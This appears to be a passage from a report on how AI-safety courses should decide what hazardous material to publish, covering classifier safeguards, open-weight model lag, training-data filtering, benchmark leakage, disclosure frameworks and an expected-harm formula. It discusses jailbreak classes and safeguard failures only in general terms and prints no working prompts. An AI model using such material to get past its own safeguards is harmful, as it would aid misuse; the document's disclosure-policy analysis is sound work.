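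Anthropic's rules also suggest what isn't worth leaving out. Its hacking classifiers are meant to block the writing of exploits, but not education, questions about historical flaws, or anything people can learn from textbooks or Wikipedia. That boundary is close to the line between levels 3 and 4. In biology, the launch version blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, says that an update reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent and let through many more educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic moved the biology boundary considerably within two months, so an author can't treat such boundaries as permanent.

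### Open-weight models

Restricting a model works only until somebody releases an equally capable one without the restrictions. In hacking, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The estimate rests mainly on 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer for tasks that resemble a whole attack.

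If the gap between open-weight and closed models stayed the same, open-weight models would have caught up with April's Mythos Preview on narrow hacking tests between August and November 2026. That estimate may be too early, because later tests put the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. AISI still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 had begun to solve long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had begun to solve them only a few months before K3, but they were still clearly better at carrying out long attacks reliably.

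Leaving out a step withholds it only temporarily. If only a restricted model can explain the step today, a free, downloadable model may be able to explain it within a year. Developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, but they can change what a model learns before they release it.

### Removing hazardous text from training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it has never been trained on text about dangerous biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dual-use biology. The stricter filter deleted all the flagged documents, a little over 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training. The milder filter differed only in the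 final stage of training, where it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with biology questions from WMDP, a public benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on these questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so they revised the test. In one version they removed every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. In another they didn't show the model the alternative answers. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and scored at about chance when they couldn't see the alternatives. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably decline.

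More impressively, when the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that someone able to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands. They think good text may be harder to get, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to create.

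A filtered model can still use hazardous information if a user supplies it or a web search finds it. O'Brien and colleagues found that another kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. A published level 5 lesson is the kind of text the filtered model lacks. Filtering therefore makes it more useful for an author to leave such information out, at least when it is hard to find elsewhere. When it is easy to find, a person could read it without the model's help.

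The study used small models and multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had kept. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Anthropic has run similar experiments, and the ML Safety Newsletter calls both sets of results preliminary.

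Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training data of a far larger model before releasing its weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The lower score may matter more in a long attack. If an attack required five successes in a row, each as likely as a success on the test, the chance of completing it would fall from about 61 to 35 per cent.

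Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders couldn't check the scores at launch because Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November but not yet released them. Maier also says the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it may keep whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and the result is little evidence of how well Moonshot's method would work on a model trained from scratch.

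### Courses as training data

Developers train models largely on text from the web, so an open course may become training data for future models. O'Brien and colleagues gave extra weight to instructive and specialist documents in the last stage of training, and a good lesson with worked solutions fits that description. If a model trained on the lesson is open-weight, what it learned stays in every copy, even if the author later deletes the page.

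One lesson is a tiny part of the training data and will rarely change what a model can do, especially if thousands of other pages contain the same information. It is more likely to matter if it contains facts that are rare elsewhere or corrects a mistake found in most sources. Those lessons would also help a human attacker most. Filters could also easily remove a harmless lesson on biosecurity policy because it contains two of the listed terms, and a model would then miss whatever the lesson might have taught it about caution.

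Publishing test questions can distort a model's score even when the questions are harmless, because the model may remember the answers from training. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions by itself but has seen the answers to 20, including 10 it would otherwise have missed. It then scores 60. This kind of leak makes a model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. Evaluators can't correct the score unless they know which questions leaked.

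People who write tests for language models often add a canary string to their files, which is a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on a document that included it. BIG-bench, a large public collection of these tests, has a canary string, but in 2023 OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had still got into GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its published results.

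A canary string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions copy the string too. A student who pastes one question into a blog post will probably leave it out. Asking a model to reproduce the string doesn't reliably show whether it has read the questions, because it may have read a copy without the string or seen the string only on a page discussing it. The string also doesn't stop human readers, and it offers no protection against misuse of a hazardous answer key. It is useful for harmless exam questions that a teacher wants to reuse, preferably on a separate page so that developers don't discard the explanations too.

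### Where leaving things out still helps

At levels 1 to 3, leaving out public material achieves almost nothing. Readers can already learn from textbooks and chatbots that safeguards fail, the general reasons why, and how to run a fair test. Anthropic's hacking classifiers are designed to let most such questions through. The main exception is a flaw that the developer hasn't yet fixed, because even a rough description may help someone else find it.

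At level 4, leaving out a detail mostly delays misuse. If a developer can block a jailbreak within a few weeks, waiting that long to publish it avoids most of the harm. The delay matters less for a simple program that any free model can write from a short description than for code that someone has tested and chosen as the best of many attempts, since a reader with a chatbot would still have to do that work. For hacking tools that only restricted models can produce, AISI's estimate suggests a delay of several months, perhaps longer for a complete attack.

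Omission is most likely to add safety at level 5, because hazardous facts don't go out of date and a filtered model may not know them. It is unclear how long this benefit lasts in biology. AISI's figure of four to seven months applies only to hacking, and the general lag of six to twelve months cited by O'Brien and colleagues dates from 2024. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when the hazard is uncertain, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. They also warn that a fact can become more dangerous when the equipment for using it gets cheaper. Even at level 5, leaving out a fact makes little difference if it appears in an ordinary textbook and any open-weight model explains it correctly.

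## How can a course decide, lesson by lesson?

A course may have dozens of lessons, and its writers can't debate each one at length. They could borrow from two published procedures for deciding what to release, one in RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* and the other in a code for alignment research that Keivan Navaie proposes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Both are for researchers deciding whether to release their own work. Neither deals with courses, and nobody has shown that either reduces harm.

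### RAND's forms and risk matrix

To decide what to publish from its own research on biological threats, RAND's Meselson Center has the head of a project fill in a first form while writing the proposal. This usually takes under half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, produce a new example of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip most of the remaining questions. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the information, the harm it could do, who might use it and how bad the result would be, then suggests precautions. The form also covers benefits, including benefits unrelated to the threat that people would lose if the work stayed secret.

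If managers approve the project, the researchers complete a longer form within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. The form takes about an hour. They estimate how likely various risks are and say what they can about preventing, detecting and tracing misuse, though "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to some questions. Before publication, they go through both forms again so that managers can compare the answers and catch unexpected hazards.

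Five steps lead from the answers to a recommendation:

1. Score the likelihood questions from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and the consequence questions from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
2. Average each set of scores.
3. Convert each average to an "anchored" score.
4. Look up the two anchored scores in a five-by-five matrix, which gives a risk group.
5. Read off the recommendation for that group.

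Under the recommendations, researchers carry on with low-risk work without restrictions. For intermediate-risk projects, they publish the results but leave out hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data. They share the results of high-risk projects only with selected people who need them, and they don't go ahead with critical-risk projects. In RAND's example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 is intermediate-risk.

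Managers can also consult an "independent review entity", a panel of experts from inside and outside the organisation, when a hazard looks new, severe or hard to judge. The panel only advises, and managers choose when to call on it, so a project could pass through the process without an outsider seeing it.

The scoring is the weakest part for anyone worried about rare disasters. Averages can hide the answer that matters most, since one consequence score of 5 and three scores of 1 average 2. The likelihood bands are also very wide. RAND adapted them from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that sets the percentages US analysts should attach to phrases such as "very unlikely". The directive has seven bands, starting at 1 per cent. RAND merged the bottom two and the top two, so a likelihood score of 1 covers anything up to 20 per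 cent.

The *Living Framework* warns that this puts a 0.01 per cent chance in the same band as a 1 per cent chance, which is a hundred times greater. For unlikely but severe events, it recommends calculating expected harm directly. It also cites a more general critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which showed that typical matrices can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. When the rarer hazards are also the more severe ones, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance would. The risks from course material may well follow that pattern, with petty misuse fairly common and catastrophe very rare. RAND's questions would therefore be more useful to a course than RAND's matrix.

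### Navaie's disclosure ladder

RAND begins by looking for hazards, whereas Navaie's code begins with a presumption of openness. Alignment researchers should release their code, data and test procedures unless they document a reason not to. A disclosure ladder sets out the options:

| Option | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure and the overall results |
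| Public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details, and with the reason logged |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted people who accept terms for handling it |
| Delayed release | The fact that material exists and the reason for the delay, followed by the material once the risk has fallen or defences exist |

The ladder sets who gets the material and when, while the five-level scale measures how much detail the material contains, so a level 4 file could in principle go on any rung. Navaie compares the idea to how drug companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug.

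Researchers who want to restrict something need a committee. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. They complete and sign a five-part template:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. How plausible that is and how much harm it would do
3. Whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would reduce the risk
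4. Which rung of the ladder applies
5. A date or condition for reviewing the decision

Any missing part is reason enough to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the type of material withheld, the rung, the review date and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can appeal against the restriction, the choice of committee members, or a restriction that has outlasted its review date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

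A reader could therefore challenge one of Navaie's restrictions, while RAND's decisions stay inside the organisation. But Navaie's template has no question about benefits, so a committee could complete it conscientiously without considering what other researchers, or students, would lose. RAND's first form includes that question, which is a good reason for a course to use parts of both.

Navaie wants more openness partly because alignment researchers seldom check one another's results. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8 per cent. Navaie classified the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

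The measure is also rather harsh, because a new paper can hardly cite replications that other people will carry out after reading it. The pilot shows that independent checks rarely appear in the papers, but others may still have done them. The lack of reported checks still matters to a teacher, who may be passing on a result that only one team has tested. If the code is public, a class can test the result too.

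Navaie says the code is "not a validated intervention". RAND tried out its questions in a tabletop exercise and on its own projects. These trials can reveal confusing questions, but not whether the answers prevent misuse.

### Seven steps for one lesson

A course could combine the two procedures as follows. Nobody has tested this version either.

1. **State the skill.** Write down what students should be able to do after the lesson.
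2. **Find the lowest level of detail that teaches it.** Begin at level 1 and go up only when students would otherwise miss the skill.
3. **Try a stand-in task.** See whether a harmless exercise or an invented case would work as well.
4. **Score what remains.** Estimate the expected harm and compare it with what students gain.
5. **Choose open, redacted or managed access.**
6. **Record the reason**, including what students lose.
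7. **Set a review date**, and name anything that should trigger an earlier review.

The first step is easy to do badly, because a vague goal like "understand jailbreaks" could justify almost any amount of detail. A more specific goal, such as "explain why a model that passed one safety test might fail another," gives the author something to check the material against.

The second step assumes that general knowledge is often the more useful part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about estimating the dangers of AI, provides some support for this from another area. Participants suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

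The first three steps come before any estimate of risk because they often make the estimate unnecessary. If students can learn the skill from a word puzzle, nobody has to estimate how many terrorists will read the lesson. The steps also save time. RAND's two initial forms take up to an hour and a half together, so a course with 40 lessons could need up to 60 hours. If 36 lessons pass a five-minute check and only four need both forms, the total is at most nine hours.

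One colleague can check the five-minute cases. A lesson that might contain level 5 material also needs a reviewer who knows the subject, because its author may not recognise a hazardous question. MLCommons's criteria for releasing parts of its jailbreak benchmark can help at step 4, particularly the question of whether attackers mainly lack information or materials.

### Estimating expected harm

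The fourth step uses a simple formula:

expected harm = readers × share with harmful intent × added chance of success × size of harm

The added chance of success is the chance with the lesson minus the chance without it. If someone would succeed 1 per cent of the time without the lesson and 1.1 per cent with it, the added chance is 0.1 percentage points. This is uplift measured as a difference instead of a ratio.

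All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a lesson has 20,000 readers, that one in 100,000 wants to do harm, and that the lesson raises such a person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points:

20,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.001 = 0.0002

The chance that a harmful act happens only because of the lesson is then about 1 in 5,000. The expected harm is $2 if the act would do $10,000 of damage and $2 million if it would do $10 billion, even though the lesson has the same readers and helps them equally in both cases.

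Doubling any one input doubles the answer, so the input that can vary most has the largest effect on it. Each row of this table changes one input. The first three rows use the $10 billion harm and allow for the original guess being ten times too high or too low.

| Input | Low value | High value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 2,000 | 200,000 | $200,000 to $20 million |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 to $20 million |
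| Added chance of success | 0.01% | 1% | $200,000 to $20 million |
| Size of harm | $10,000 | $10 billion | $2 to $2 million |

The size of the harm matters most in this example because it varies by a factor of a million, while the other three inputs each vary by a factor of a hundred. The $10,000 harm produces an expected loss of $2,000 when the other inputs are all at their high values, and the $10 billion harm produces the same loss when they are all at their low values. An author would have to be wrong about all three, in opposite directions for the two lessons, for the minor harm to look as bad as the major one.

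But if a lesson adds nothing to an attacker's chance of success, its expected harm is zero, however terrible the act would be.

RAND's matrix would not show most of these differences. The chance of a harmful act is 0.02 per cent in the original example and between 0.002 and 0.2 per cent in the first three rows of the table. All are below 1 per cent, where ODNI's lowest band starts, so all would get a likelihood score of 1. The matrix could distinguish the $10,000 harm from the $10 billion harm by their consequence scores, but not an expected loss of $200,000 from one of $20 million.

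The share of readers with harmful intent is probably the hardest input to estimate, and it may vary by lesson, since people who want to misuse a model have more reason to open a page about jailbreaks than one about statistics. The number of readers should include people who see copies of the lesson, which the author can't count. However, authors don't need precise values for either, because they can do little about their readers' intentions and presumably don't want fewer readers. They can change the amount of detail, which affects the added chance of success, and the subject, which affects the size of the harm.

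The expected harm has to be weighed against the detailed lesson's added benefit over the next safest version, rather than over no lesson at all. An expected harm of $2 million across 20,000 readers is $100 per reader, so the added detail would have to be worth at least $100 to the average reader. With the $10,000 harm, the figure is a hundredth of a cent. Detail could also prevent disasters by training better evaluators. On these figures, a lesson with a greater than 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster would do more good than harm. Hardly anyone could defend such an estimate to within a factor of ten, but the formula is still good enough to identify the few lessons that need careful thought.

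### A survey of jailbreak classes

Suppose a course wants a lesson on the main classes of jailbreak. Some university courses already assign research on jailbreaks. The public syllabus for Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A* includes a session on robustness and misuse where students choose from papers on attacks and red teaming and then hold a debate.

The skill is to explain why different safeguards fail and to judge what a developer's tests have covered. Level 2 detail is enough for explaining the failures, but judging the tests needs some level 3 detail, because students have to know how a fair test works. They can practise on a chatbot that guards a made-up password.

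The remaining material is a general description that readers can find in papers or get from a chatbot. Suppose it adds one in a million to the chance that somebody planning a catastrophe succeeds. With the same readers and a $10 billion harm, the expected harm is $2,000, or 10 cents a reader, so the lesson can be open.

The author leaves out working prompts, any ranking of them, and any flaw that a developer hasn't yet fixed. The lesson doesn't need these things, so the author has nothing to redact and doesn't need a committee. If a new flaw would make a particularly good example, the author can use Navaie's option of delayed release, teaching the general type of flaw now and discussing the new one after it is fixed.

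The author can record in one sentence that the lesson stops at level 3 because students don't need live prompts to meet its aim. The author should review that record each time the course runs and open every link, since a page that once held only a paper may now also have a file of prompts.

### An elicitation exercise on harmless puzzles

In the second lesson, students improve an agent that solves word puzzles. They learn to get a model's best performance and to tell a real improvement from luck. A written procedure at level 3 would teach part of this, but beginners also benefit from working code, so the lowest suitable level is 4. The puzzles themselves serve as the stand-in task.

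At level 4 the author should still do the estimate. The puzzles are harmless, but a person could apply what they learn about managing an agent to something harmful. We can only guess how much this would help them. If the exercise added one in ten million to the chance of a $10 billion harm, the expected loss would be $1,000, or five cents per reader. If that guess is a hundred times too low, the loss is still $5 per reader. In return, students learn to avoid tests that make a dangerous model look safe, so the case for publishing the exercise with its full solutions is strong.

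The decision covers only the puzzles. If a new instructor replaced them with questions about pathogens, or added notes on which settings most improved a model's biology answers, the lesson would have to go through all seven steps again. A student project that uses other material would also have to go through them. Students should fill in the short form before they start such a project, because it is much easier to suggest a different target then than to ask a student to withdraw finished work.

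The record should say that the code is at level 4 and that the author published it deliberately. Otherwise a later reviewer may assume somebody made a mistake. The review date can be a year away. It can be earlier if someone runs a controlled trial of a similar exercise, because the author could then replace the guess about added chance with a measurement.

### A biology evaluation with real questions

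The third lesson would give students real questions and answers from a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Its stated aim covers two skills. The first is designing a capability test, marking it and interpreting the score. The second is judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct and dangerous.

Students can learn the first skill at level 3. They can write questions about a safe laboratory procedure, argue about what a good score would mean, and study a published sample question with its hazardous words blacked out. They can use an invented case to consider whether to publish the test. Only the second skill requires level 5, and an alignment course can't teach that skill anyway.

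If the course posted the real questions anyway, the original figures might apply: an added chance of 0.1 percentage points, a harm of $10 billion and an expected loss of $2 million. A pandemic could cost far more. General readers would get almost nothing from the real questions that the harmless ones don't give them, so the open lesson should leave the real ones out.

Managed access for a few specialists looks much safer, but the file could still leak. If 20 people receive it and the formula's other inputs stay the same, the expected loss falls to $2,000. A 1 per cent chance that the file leaks to the original 20,000 readers would add $20,000, ten times the expected loss from the 20 recipients. Better storage that halved the chance of a leak would therefore save $10,000, compared with about $1,000 for better vetting that halved the share of recipients with harmful intent. A course with a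 shared folder and no security staff should probably not hold such a file.

Specialists can apply to an organisation that already runs an access scheme. Some participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop wanted the amount of detail a body receives to depend on its security clearance or legal duties. That idea suits the biology test, and so does Wybitul's proposal to check who is asking. But Wybitul leaves the choice of verification methods and risk categories to later work, so a course author would have to settle both before admitting anyone.

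Since the course is withholding something that people might reasonably ask for, it needs a fuller record than the other two lessons. A public entry based on Navaie's log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Real test questions and answers about pathogens |
| Reason | They could contribute to very serious harm, and students can learn test design without them |
| Cost to students | No practice in judging hazardous biological answers |
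| Offered instead | Questions about a safe laboratory procedure and one redacted sample |
| Access | Qualified researchers apply to the organisation that holds the test |
| Decided by | The course leader, an outside biosecurity specialist and a teacher from another course, all named |
| Next review | In 12 months, or when the organisation changes its access rules |
| Objections | An email address, with a second review by different people |

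The entry names a broad category without indicating which questions are the most dangerous. Delayed release makes less sense here than for a jailbreak, since the facts won't go out of date. The review could lead to more openness if a good defence appears, or to less if the facts become easier to use.

### Where reviews go wrong

Narrow rules are more defensible than blanket bans, though bans are tempting because they take almost no effort to apply. A ban on jailbreaks would remove the first lesson, which mostly summarises public research, and a ban on level 4 material would remove the solutions to a word puzzle. Beginners would lose the most. A narrow rule such as "No real questions about dangerous pathogens on the public site" is right for nearly every lesson it covers, and saves the authors from repeating the same argument. There should still be some way to ask for an exception.

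Restricting material without giving a reason causes a different problem. Students can't tell whether the material was dangerous, under copyright or just unfinished, and the next author can't tell whether the reason still holds. Navaie worries that researchers could use information hazards as an excuse to withhold inconvenient details. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, would guard against this with a confidential panel. The panel would check that withheld material was sensitive enough to justify the restriction, and could relax the restriction if it wasn't. Authors who couldn't show their evidence even to the panel could still mention their claim as context, but couldn't rely on it as strong evidence.

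Teachers could treat unseen evidence the same way. If an instructor says that a model can help with a biological attack but can't share the evidence with the class, students should hear who made the claim and who has checked it. They can then give the claim some weight without treating it as established.

The choice of reviewers may matter as much as the form they fill in. A reviewer who will get the blame if a lesson is misused, but no credit if students learn from it, has a strong incentive to recommend cuts. Navaie's minimum committee has two outside members to consider safety and the subject, but nobody to represent learners. Michael Osterholm complained of the opposite bias in the bird flu case, where the experts advising the board did the same kind of research. A course can guard against both biases by asking one person who teaches the subject and one who has nothing to gain from the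 lesson to review it.

A course should be careful about giving each reviewer a veto. Suppose three reviewers each have a one in five chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless lesson. If their mistakes are independent and any one of them can block the lesson, it will be blocked nearly half the time. For most lessons it is better to have the reviewers advise and a named person decide, as RAND does. A veto is easier to justify for level 5 material, because a wrong approval can't be undone, while a wrong refusal means students miss one exercise.
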